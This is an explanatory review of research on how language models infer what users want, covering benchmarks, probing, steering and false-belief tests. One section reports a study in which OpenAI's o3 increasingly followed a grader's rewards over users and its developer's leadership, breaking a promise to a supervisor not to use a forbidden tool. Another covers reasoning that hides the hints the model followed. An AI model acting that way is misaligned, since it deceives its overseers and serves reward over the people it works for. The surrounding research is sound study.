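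Gaps are harder to find in a long document that gives no sign of where they are. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collected 163 real gaps in descriptions of research methods, from reports and online discussions by people who had tried to implement the methods. One description didn't define "activated parameters" clearly enough for a reader to know how large to make part of a network. To notice such a gap, a model has to recognize that two competent readers could follow the same text and implement the method differently.

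GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, correctly described the gap in 40.5% of cases. When it also had to name the type of gap, it described 16.0% correctly and scored 9.6% for getting both the description and the type right. It was much better at asking about a gap than at finding one. When the researchers told it what the gap was, 80.6% of its requests for information would have resolved the problem, compared with 13.6% when it had to find the gap itself. In a sample of 50 cases, it wrote a complete description 98% of the time when it had the missing information and 14% when it didn't.

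A model would have scored nothing for finding a genuine gap other than the one listed, but this can't explain most of the failures. When the researchers audited the documents, the listed gap was real, the most important and the only one of its kind in 94.5% of cases. People also found the gaps more reliably than the models on a sample of the same documents. A model that is able to ask clarifying questions can therefore still fail to ask one because it doesn't detect that anything is missing.

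### Wishes that users show

A request can be vague even though the user's behaviour makes the goal fairly clear. In the HandMeThat test, a person does several household chores towards an unstated goal and then asks a robot for something in vague terms. Some requests are literal, and others require the robot to infer the goal from the earlier chores. The robot can't resolve the hardest requests without knowing the person's preferences.

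Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, gave 400 of these stories to four models, the largest being GPT-5. In one method, the researchers told the model to work out the person's goal before choosing an action. In the other, they added computer-generated descriptions and pictures of each chore. There was no significant difference between the methods for any model at any level of difficulty. Performance depended mainly on the model and how ambiguous the request was. The stories already stated every relevant fact, so the pictures added no new information.

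In another test, Dong and colleagues had models predict which of three flights a simulated traveller would choose. The model saw the traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and could ask questions. Flights differed in eight respects, including price, airline and number of stops, and travellers cared about these to different degrees. The request is the same for every traveller, so a model that picks what most people would like will do badly for someone with unusual tastes. It can do well by inferring that traveller's preferences from the earlier choices.

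*FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build websites for simulated users who express their goals in words or drawings. It contains 100 conversations of ten turns each. The program that plays the user first clears up ambiguous references, changing "the submit button", for instance, to "the submit button on the right", so the models have less to infer. Drawings leave out more than words do. Ten of the twelve models that could read drawings met fewer of the user's requirements with them than with words. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met 75.0% with words and 68.7% with drawings. A common mistake was to copy the sketched layout without making the page work.

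Models that make this mistake seem to reproduce a drawing without working out what it is for. But they may also have had trouble reading the drawings. Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 45.5% with words to 59.3% with drawings, so not every model has this difficulty. Among the stronger models, poor usability came mostly from design flaws such as awkward navigation. Avoiding these flaws requires knowing what nearly all users want but seldom mention.

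Sometimes the user doesn't yet have a complete goal. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often form their preferences during the conversation, with the help of an assistant's questions, examples and explanations. *AcCoRD* (2026) includes preferences that users recognise only after the agent shows them relevant information, so asking about them directly doesn't work. In such cases, a test that grades the model's first answer against a fixed goal would be using a goal that did not exist when the user made the request.

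### Written reasoning as evidence

Models that reason in writing before they answer often discuss what the user wants. If this text faithfully showed how the model reached its answer, it would be direct evidence that the model had worked out a goal. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt with no worked examples made models much better at solving reasoning problems. Developers now train models with reinforcement learning to reason at length by default.

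To check whether a model's reasoning is faithful, researchers can add something to the prompt that changes the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds a sentence in which a Stanford professor favours a particular option. If the model switches to that option but its reasoning never mentions the professor, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

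Estimates of how often models acknowledge the hints they follow vary widely. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 models followed a misleading hint. The models left the hint entirely unacknowledged in only 11.8% of cases, but in more than half they acknowledged it in their reasoning and not in the answer. The difference between the studies may be partly because they used different models, and partly because a model can acknowledge a hint without admitting that it relied on it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

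Another check is to find when the model settles on its answer. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that on easier exam questions, researchers could predict the final answer from a model's hidden states long before the written reasoning revealed it. On harder questions, the answer emerged as the reasoning progressed. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often reach a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop reasoning. Cutting the text off at that point made it up to 55% shorter and hardly affected accuracy. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) cautions that being able to read an answer from the hidden states doesn't mean the model has decided on it.

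These results suggest that a model's reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to do the task, which *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) also reports from earlier work. Reversed instructions may be such a case, since the version of Qwen3 that reasoned first obeyed them much more often than the version that didn't. For a simple request, a model that writes "the user wants a short explanation" could be commenting on an answer it had already chosen. A better test would change what the model believes someone wants and check whether its answer changes too.

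### Whose wishes the answer follows

During reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores the model's answers. Developers want it to reward what they and the users want, so a model that tries to score well usually behaves just like one that tries to serve users. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, made OpenAI's o3 believe that the grader rewarded something different.

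They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one set, the grader preferred one way of writing Python code and users preferred another. The documents described these preferences but never showed a model acting on them. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If f and g are the two styles, the researchers compared how often the copies used f:

gap = R(grader wants f, users want g) − R(grader wants g, users want f)

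Here R is the share of answers written in style f. If the first copy uses f in 70% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the users would have a negative gap. Both copies read roughly equal amounts about the two parties' preferences, so reading about a style can't by itself explain the gap.

Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the model might have treated them as false, or recognised a test and tailored its answer to what the testers seemed to want. The researchers also had to give the two parties opposite preferences because, in early trials, models that learned one party's preferences sometimes attributed them to other parties too.

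Højmark and colleagues tested four versions of o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

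The researchers then set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but needed the tool to complete its work. These are the percentages of runs in which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40 | 87 |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | 24 | 9 |

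The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. It broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task as it did before reading any documents. When it learned instead that the grader rewards honesty, it mostly kept its promise, even though OpenAI's leadership, according to the documents, wanted the task finished.

To check the method, the researchers trained other models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party correctly. But on three of the four tests, a model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader, but the method might also understate how much users matter to a model. Such a bias wouldn't explain why the gap grew between versions of o3. The evidence for that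 growth comes from a single training run, though, and a model with safety training might behave differently.

Reading the models' reasoning would have revealed only some of this. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a clear example, the user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, the model explicitly set the user's request aside. On tests designed to bring out this behaviour, the early and late versions discussed graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%.

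The experiment is evidence that a model can act on a belief about what someone wants. The preferences were not in the prompt, and the training documents contained no examples of a model following them. A model that only matched the prompt to similar text would have had no basis for favouring one party's preference over the other's. But the party whose wishes mattered most was often not the person who made the request. A model could therefore answer a user well because it had inferred what a grader would reward, and fail that user when the user wanted something else.

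The same pressure might help explain why models guess when they should ask. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn not to mention ambiguities they notice because training rewards answers people rate as helpful. Ji and colleagues likewise think that rewards for completing tasks encourage agents to act. Neither study tested its explanation. But if a grader gives credit only for finished tasks, training could teach an agent to delete one copy of the report instead of asking which one the user meant.

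## Looking for the speaker's intent inside the model

Højmark and colleagues inferred from o3's choices whose preferences it followed. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also look in its hidden states for a representation of the speaker's goal and try to change it.

### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. Suppose they want to know whether a model distinguishes people who want praise from people who want criticism. They collect messages of both kinds, run the model on each one, and save the hidden state h at some layer just before the reply begins. A linear probe then calculates

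P(wants praise | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of each number times its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probe sorts the training messages well. The researchers then test it on other messages.

A hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can find accidental differences between almost any two groups of messages. To measure this, researchers shuffle the labels and train the probe again. If it still scores 60%, then a score of 60% with the real labels is not evidence of a real difference. A probe may also succeed only because one group of messages contains the word "proud" and the other contains "flaws". Researchers therefore compare the probe with a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in a message but not their order, and test both on phrasings that were not in the training messages.

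Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses what the probe found. For example, a model's hidden states may reveal whether a message uses British spelling even if the reply would be the same either way. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing linear probes as tests of what information is present.

Steering tests whether a direction in the hidden states can affect behaviour. While the model writes its reply, the researchers replace h with

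h′ = h + c × v

where v is the direction, often the probe's own weights, and c sets the strength. If adding the direction for "wants praise" produces more praise, the direction can influence the reply. Any large enough change might disturb the model, though, so researchers also add random directions of the same length. Even a specific effect doesn't prove that the model normally relies on that direction, because the added numbers may influence the reply by a route that the model seldom uses.

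### Vectors that carry a task

Some of the clearest results come from tasks that the prompt demonstrates with examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*) replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word such as "Plum", so that the hidden state at the final arrow couldn't contain the answer, and saved that state. They then gave the model only "Corn →" and inserted the saved state at the arrow. Across 18 simple tasks, models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples, compared with 10–20% when the researchers inserted nothing.

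The inserted state could override the examples in the prompt. In one test, the prompt showed letters followed by the next letter of the alphabet, but the inserted state came from prompts about capitalising letters. The model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this information to a few attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between tokens. They gave a model examples with the answers shuffled, so that the task was no longer clear, and then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct examples:

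effect of a head = P(right answer | output replaced) − P(right answer | output unchanged)

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the most influential heads. For GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion parameters, ten heads were enough. On six tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or its French translation, GPT-J was right 5.5% of the time when the prompt contained only the word, and 57.5% when the researchers added the vector. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 improved from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could answer after seeing ten examples. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. When a prompt began "When I think of the word" and stopped just before saying what the word usually means, GPT-J continued with the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector for opposites and 67.7% of the time with it.

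These results fit the Bayesian account of task choice. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues tested whether instructions work in the same way as examples (*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, 2025). They extracted function vectors from short instructions such as "Map a country to its capital city". Adding these vectors to prompts without an instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Instructions, like examples, therefore produce a compact representation of the task that can control the answer.

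But examples produced a different record. Davidson and colleagues picked the 20 most influential heads for examples and the 20 for instructions. Only seven heads were in both groups in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models, and only four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. The groups should have overlapped much more if a model identified the task in the same place whether the user gave examples or instructions. They can't rule out a shared representation that their method missed. The vectors from examples may also be less abstract than they seem, since *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt.

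Extracting vectors from instructions worked better in post-trained models than in base models. In one model family with published intermediate versions, the vectors became more effective after instruction tuning and again after training on preferred answers, but hardly changed in the final reinforcement-learning stage. But several base models could use vectors taken from their post-trained versions. Post-training may therefore have made instructions better at triggering procedures that the base models already had.

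A user's explicit requirements can leave a similar trace. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared a model's hidden states on pairs of requests, such as one for facts about the footballer Lionel Messi and the same request with an instruction to answer in JSON, a data format. The average difference over many pairs gave a direction for "use JSON". When the researchers left the instruction out of the prompt and steered the model with directions like this instead, the share of answers that followed the instruction rose from about 10% to about 30%. Stating the instruction in words raised the share to 60–90%, so the directions captured only part of its effect. Stronger steering isn't a simple remedy, because *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026)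 points out that too much steering makes the text worse.

In all these experiments, the prompt demonstrated or stated the task or condition. A direction for JSON inside the model may show how it represents the requirement, but not whether it represents why the user wants JSON.

### Recognition or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant* (July 2026), the independent researcher Alex Kwon looked inside a model for the goal of the person writing to it. Earlier researchers had probed for the beliefs of characters in stories, but Kwon knew of no one who had probed for the sender's goal.

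Kwon's messages come in pairs, and in each message someone shares something they have made. One sender wants recognition and the other wants criticism. Both messages end with the same words, such as "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now," and only the openings differ. In one, the sender is proud of the birdhouse and seldom shows anyone his work. In the other, he asks for bluntness because he wants to hear about flaws before publishing. There were 60 objects and eight phrasings of each wish. Kwon trained each probe on seven phrasings and tested it on the eighth.

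Further tests removed other clues. In one, both senders made an explicit request, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting that only one of them had asked for something. In another, neither sender stated a wish. One birdhouse was a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests a wish for appreciation, and the other was going into a portfolio, which suggests a wish for scrutiny. These are the accuracies in percent, where guessing would score 50:

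| Messages | Models | Probe | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wish clear from the opening | 6 post-trained | 100 | 46–48 |
| Wish clear from the opening | 2 base | 99 | About chance |
| Both senders make a request | 4 post-trained | 90–100 | 69 |
| Wish must be inferred | 6 post-trained | 87–95 | 65 |

The probe for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model never scored above 61% with shuffled labels at the layers for which Kwon gives figures. A probe trained on the constructed messages also correctly classified all 23 messages Kwon wrote freely, including one from someone who had been sober for six months and wanted to tell somebody. The base-model result supports Andreas's argument that learning to predict text can lead a model to represent the writer.

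The bag-of-words comparison is less strict than it looks because it treats "flaws" and "mistakes" as unrelated, whereas a language model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways from the start. A probe could therefore do well on a new phrasing by detecting that its words are about faults, without any inference about the sender. But Kwon's results at different layers count against this explanation. When the same phrasings appeared in training and testing, the probe scored 100% at layer 6, so information about the words had reached the end of the message by then. With new phrasings, it scored 74% at layer 6 and reached 100% only at layer 24. The later layers seem to have added something more general than the words.

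### Acting on the sender's wish

Kwon then checked whether the models gave people the recognition they wanted. A reply honoured the wish if it acknowledged the work without offering feedback. Three people, including Kwon, judged 60 of the replies without knowing which ones came from a steered model, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic scoring on 88%. The table gives the percentage of 60 messages for which each model honoured the wish:

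| Model | Normally | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 65 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 60 | 95 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 57 | 85 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 82 | 90 |
| Mistral, 7B | 88 | 92 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93 | 96 |

The first three models often offered feedback nobody had asked for, although a probe could detect what the sender wanted from their hidden states. Steering mostly corrected this, and the other three models had little to correct. Even without steering, the smallest Qwen model honoured the sender's wish 93% of the time when a prompt stated it. A vaguer prompt, which told the model to consider what the person was looking for, lowered the rate at which it did so from 65% to 45%. Kwon suggests that the model took this prompt as permission to help.

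The steering results are weaker than the probe results. Kwon limited the steered replies to 40 tokens. In a separate test on 24 messages, the smallest Qwen model offered feedback in 3 steered replies when the limit was 45 tokens, but in 17 when it was 100. In the longer replies, it congratulated the sender first and then went back to giving advice. The steering effect lasted much better in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

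The comparison with random directions was also close. Steering the smallest Qwen model towards "wants criticism" produced feedback in 17 of 24 replies, and steering it towards "wants recognition" produced it in 3, a difference of 14. The largest difference from any of 48 random directions was 13. The direction from the probe is therefore unusual, but other changes to the hidden states could have nearly as large an effect.

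Kwon tried two other contrasts. In the first, senders wanted either to vent or to solve a problem. The smallest Qwen model respected the wish to vent 70% of the time without steering and 98% with it, but a bag-of-words classifier could identify the wish with 79% accuracy. In the second, senders wanted either support or help, and the model had to infer which. Probes scored 71–86%, compared with 57% for the bag of words. Steering increased the share of replies that only offered support, but random directions changed the replies as much as the probe's direction. This contrast therefore gives no evidence that the representation of the wish affects the reply.

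### Whether the model "gets it"

Kwon concludes that when a model misses what a sender wants, it has usually represented the intent but failed at readout, the step in which that information shapes the reply. On this view, it is usually false to say that the model "does not get it."

The probe may instead be detecting the reply the model is about to write. Kwon took the hidden state just before the reply began, when the model might already have been preparing congratulations or advice. But on the smallest Qwen model, guessing the sender's wish from whether the reply offered feedback would have been right only about 70% of the time, while the probe was right every time. Kwon also trained a classifier to predict from the hidden states whether the reply would offer feedback. Its direction was almost unrelated to the probe's, with a cosine of 0.09 to 0.13 across three models, where 0 means unrelated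 and 1 means identical.

This makes it unlikely that the probe only detects that the reply will contain feedback. It could still detect something else about the reply, such as its warmth. To rule that out, researchers could tell the model to answer every message with only the word "received". If a probe could still identify what the sender wanted, it couldn't be relying on differences between the replies.

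Emotional tone is another possible explanation, since a birthday present is a warmer subject than a portfolio. Kwon trained probes on warm messages and tested them on neutral ones. Accuracy was 83% for the smallest Qwen model but only 63% for Llama, compared with 50% for guessing. Tone therefore can't explain all of the probe results, but the representation of the wish changes with the tone, especially in Llama. A person who understood that the sender wanted criticism would recognise that wish whether the message was cheerful or flat.

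The probes also distinguished between only two wishes. Many web pages contain a proud announcement followed by congratulations, or a request for review followed by criticism. A model that had learned to tell these exchanges apart would pass Kwon's tests even if it didn't represent anyone's goal. In Xie and colleagues' terms, the probe may have detected a property of the document rather than the sender's goal. Grice's test of cancelling an implicature could help distinguish these possibilities. If the sender adds that his mother is a carpenter who notices every bad joint, the birthday present no longer suggests that he only wants appreciation. The probe's output should change with that remark if it reflects his goal, rather than just the fact that this is a birthday message.

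The largest model Kwon examined was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. When the sender's wish was stated, probes identified it with 99% accuracy, and the model honoured the wish for recognition 78% of the time. When the wish had to be inferred, those figures were 93% and 77%. Outsiders can't access the hidden states of the strongest commercial models, so repeating the experiment on them requires the developer's cooperation.

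### How post-training changes the readout

In *Represented but misread* (November 2026), Laubrock compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, and whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. The study shows how information in a model's hidden states can fail to reach its answer, and how training can change that, though neither judgment concerns anyone's intent.

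Laubrock scored both the probes and the models' answers by how well they ordered the texts:

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into standard deviations. A d′ of 0 is chance. A d′ of 1.35 means that 83% of such pairs are in the right order, and a negative value means that most are in the wrong order. These are some of the larger changes:

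| Judgment | Model | Probe | Answers before post-training | Answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author of newspaper text | Qwen3, 8B | 1.65 to 3.14 across models | −0.36 | −1.01 |
| Author of textbook summary | Gemma 3, 12B | 2.36 to 3.73 across models | 1.64 | 0.68 |
| Truth of negated statement | OLMo 2, 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Truth of negated statement | Apertus 1.5, 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 |

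Post-training made judgments of authorship worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, and worse by 0.34 on average across all 18. It greatly improved judgments of negated statements in models whose base versions had judged them badly. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes were perfect before and after post-training, so the base models' hidden states already contained the answer.

To find out where the change occurred, Laubrock copied hidden states between versions of the same model. In one test, the tuned Apertus model judged textbook summaries at chance, with a d′ of −0.04, while its base model scored 0.43. Inserting the base model's hidden states for the summary halfway through the network didn't help, but inserting those for the question after the summary raised the tuned model's score to 0.41. By that depth, the two versions differed in how they used the text at the question, not in how they represented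 it.

This wasn't true of OLMo 2. Copying the tuned model's hidden states for a negated statement into the base model at layer 12 produced 82% of the improvement. Instruction tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement itself. Laubrock therefore finds only partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining.

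Laubrock also tested whether training data could set the direction of the readout. He trained copies of the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 judgments of who had written a news text. On separate newspaper texts, d′ was 2.18 with correct labels and −0.06 with random labels. On students' chat messages, however, training with correct news labels lowered d′ to −0.58, while a probe could still identify the author about as well as before. The model had learned to judge by differences between AI-written and human news that don't distinguish AI-written chat from human chat.

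The same thing could happen with intent. If most training conversations reward advice, a model might learn to give advice even when its hidden states indicate that the sender wants only recognition. Kwon's results fit this explanation but don't test it, because the behavioural comparison didn't include base models. Copying hidden states between a base model and its post-trained version, as Laubrock did, could show whether post-training causes the unwanted feedback.

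Laubrock's results also suggest caution about Kwon's probes. A classifier given only word frequencies identified authorship as well as the probes did, and so did a probe on the average of the network's initial word representations. A probe trained on newspaper texts put chat messages in the wrong order. A probe that is highly accurate on one set of messages therefore may not detect the same property elsewhere.

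A model may also be unable to report much of what it represents. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a reportable subset of representations in a band of intermediate layers.

### What a frontier model represents about its users

A user's goal often depends on who the user is. Kwon notes that earlier researchers used probes to read user attributes from hidden states. But a probe finds only the property it was trained to find, so researchers have to guess in advance what a model might represent. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that avoids this guesswork by turning hidden states into ordinary sentences. The paper applies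 it to Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 4.6.

The method uses two modified copies of the model. One copy, V, describes a hidden state in words, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the hidden state from the description. Training reduces the average error

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description that omits something important makes the hidden state harder to rebuild, so training favours informative descriptions. The descriptions mentioned user traits that the context implied, such as gender or occupation.

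The researchers could also steer the model by editing a description of its hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, rebuilt a hidden state from each version, and steered the model with the difference between the two. About half the time, this changed the ending of the second line, usually to "mouse" or "house". In another simple test, editing a description changed which answers the model treated as likely to earn a reward. Højmark and colleagues had studied this question through behaviour alone.

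An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had mistakenly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne. In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions named that language well before the model began writing in it.

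The researchers traced this behaviour to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The model appears to have inferred something unsaid about the user, wrongly, and acted on it. But it could also have learned from these examples that English with certain features comes before an answer in Russian, without representing a Russian speaker. The descriptions support the idea that it made an inference about the user, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they sometimes contain invented details, even when the general theme is right. "Russian" may have been in the hidden state, while the story about the user's first language may have come from the copy of the model that wrote the description.

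## False-belief tests and the mechanisms behind them

People's requests depend on what they believe as well as what they want. Researchers have studied how models track beliefs much more than how they represent a sender's wishes. Their main tool is the false-belief task, which psychologists have used with children since 1983. In one story from *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is gone, Marta moves the wine to the fridge to cool it. David comes home and wants to put out the wine. The question is where he thinks it is.

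The right answer is the garage, because David didn't see Marta move the wine. A child who says "the fridge" is reporting where the wine is, not where David thinks it is. In a control version, David is there when Marta moves the wine, so the right answer is the fridge. Psychologists usually take success as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others.

Suppose David now asks Marta to bring the wine in from the garage. If she does exactly what he says, she will come back with nothing. He mentions the garage only because he wrongly believes the wine is there, so she should get it from the fridge. A listener who misjudges what a speaker believes can therefore misread the request. But the false-belief task tests only half of this problem. The model is told what David wants and has to work out what he believes, whereas with most instructions the listener has to work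 out the goal. A model could pass every false-belief test and still fail to work out why someone wants an account of the Moon landing.

### Passing the test and breaking it

In February 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models solved false-belief tasks about as well as young children, and suggested that the ability had emerged from learning language. Within weeks, Tomer Ullman replied that GPT-3 failed when he changed the stories in ways that seem trivial to people. In the version of the paper that Kosinski published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. Using a test called *SimpleToM*, Yuling Gu and colleagues found that models could infer what a character knew when asked directly, but were worse at using this to predict what the character would do.

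Newer models handle altered stories better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories based on Ullman's alterations, since the originals may be in the training data. They tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3 mini and a Claude model with and without written reasoning. Claude got full marks on five of the seven types of alteration with reasoning, but on only one without it. In one story, Jake himself puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes". Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, which would be right in the usual version of this test, where the character has never seen inside the box. When asked why, it corrected itself.

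All five set-ups scored zero on one type of alteration. In one example, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves the flower to a suitcase. In its reasoning, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest. But the top of a chest is in plain view, so Adu would see at once that the flower had gone. De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they couldn't visualise the scene. Claude's remark suggests a simpler explanation, that it recognised a familiar kind of story and gave the familiar answer. Adding to the story that Adu can see the top of the chest from the door would help to decide between these explanations, because the models would no longer need to visualise the scene.

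### How much text alone can teach

Most of the models in this dispute were commercial ones, whose training data and size outsiders don't know. Trott and colleagues instead tested 41 models with public weights, from five families. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. The versions varied whether the character saw the move and which location the story mentioned first and last, so a model couldn't succeed just by repeating the latest one. The researchers then compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word:

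log odds = log P(original location) − log P(new location)

If a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10, the log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. The log odds should be positive when David missed the move and negative when he saw it.

In 14 of the 41 models, the log odds changed reliably depending on whether the character had seen the move. The models' average accuracy was 56.4%, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and the best models reached 74.5%. In an earlier experiment with the same stories, 613 people averaged 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction tuning made no significant difference, and an untuned version of OLMo 2 was among the best models. This suggests that any sensitivity these models have to beliefs comes mostly from pretraining, as we would expect from Andreas's argument.

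Both people and models were also more likely to choose the original location when the final sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". People often say "thinks" when they suspect that someone is wrong, and a model can learn that association from text. The effect of the wording on people was close to the middle of the range for the models, but the effect of what the character had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

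Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language can account for the effect of "thinks" but not for all of people's sensitivity to what others know. The first conclusion is safer, because the second depends on how well the tested models represent what anyone could learn from text, and they include none of the strongest closed models. Still, when the researchers tried larger open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, the best scored only 73.4%.

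### Acting on what someone believes

A model may have been trained on so many stories about mistaken characters that it can describe their beliefs without tracking them. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) therefore makes the model a player in a game. The model and its teammate, B, play against C and D. Players see objects go into containers only while they are in the room. The model then learns which player will have to name the contents of a container, and chooses whether to tell someone something, ask someone something or pass. A correct answer earns the team one point, while telling or asking loses it half a point.

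Suppose B puts an apple in the bag and leaves, and D then replaces it with a ball. If B has to name what is in the bag, B will say "apple" and score nothing. The model should spend half a point to tell B about the ball, which will earn a whole point. If B had stayed in the room, telling B would waste half a point.

Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, models released before GPT-5 in August 2025 did no better than chance on any task, while the most recent models matched people at judging what other players knew or believed. With written reasoning, even the older models did well at this. The human comparison is rough because it involved only ten people, recruited through chat channels about AI alignment.

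Two results suggest that the successful models were tracking beliefs. Adding irrelevant events to a scenario had little effect on the accuracy of models that answered without reasoning, but adding changes to what a player knew or believed lowered it, even when the number of events stayed the same. Matching the scenario to familiar stories would not easily explain why those changes mattered more than other events.

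Ackerman also gave some of the more successful models a list of what each player knew or believed instead of the story. These are their average scores in percent, without written reasoning, where guessing would score 50:

| What the model has to judge | From the story | From the list |
|---|---|---|
| Whether its own information is out of date | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Whether its teammate's information is out of date | 89.3 | 98.1 |
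| Whether its teammate's belief is true or false | 64.3 | 97.4 |
| Whether it is dealing with a teammate or an opponent | 60.9 | 76.6 |

The models understood the rules well enough to act on the list. They could also answer questions about the stories, and were right 99.7% of the time when Ackerman asked what a teammate falsely believed was in the container. But they often failed to take such beliefs into account when choosing an action, the same gap that *SimpleToM* had reported. Their most common mistake was to tell a player something when they should have passed. Models trained to be helpful may tell by default, and the story may not have been clear enough to override that default, but Ackerman did not test this explanation.

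In Ackerman's game, no model did notably better than chance at recognising gaps in its own knowledge unless it could reason in writing. In the scenarios that test this, the model's character leaves the room while others stay behind, so it should ask its teammate what has changed. Agents that guess what a vague request means may have a similar weakness, though many of them reason before acting, which helped a lot in the game.

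The task with opponents comes closest to testing intent, because the model has to consider whether the other player is on its side. But the rules state who is on which team, so the model doesn't need to infer anyone's goal. The models did worst on this task, even with the list.

A game can also reward inferring an opponent's plans from their moves. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), models and people played against computer programs that adapted to their choices. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned to suit the opponent and did better than people. In another game, telling models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own raised every model's winnings, even those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose predictions were less accurate than random guessing. Higher winnings therefore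 don't prove that a model predicts its opponent better.

### How a model looks up a belief

In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that probes could read a character's belief from a model's hidden states and that steering could change it. Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues reported that information about the true state of the world appears in the earliest layers and information about the main character's beliefs in the middle ones. Models therefore contain information about both, but this doesn't explain what determines which one they use when they answer.

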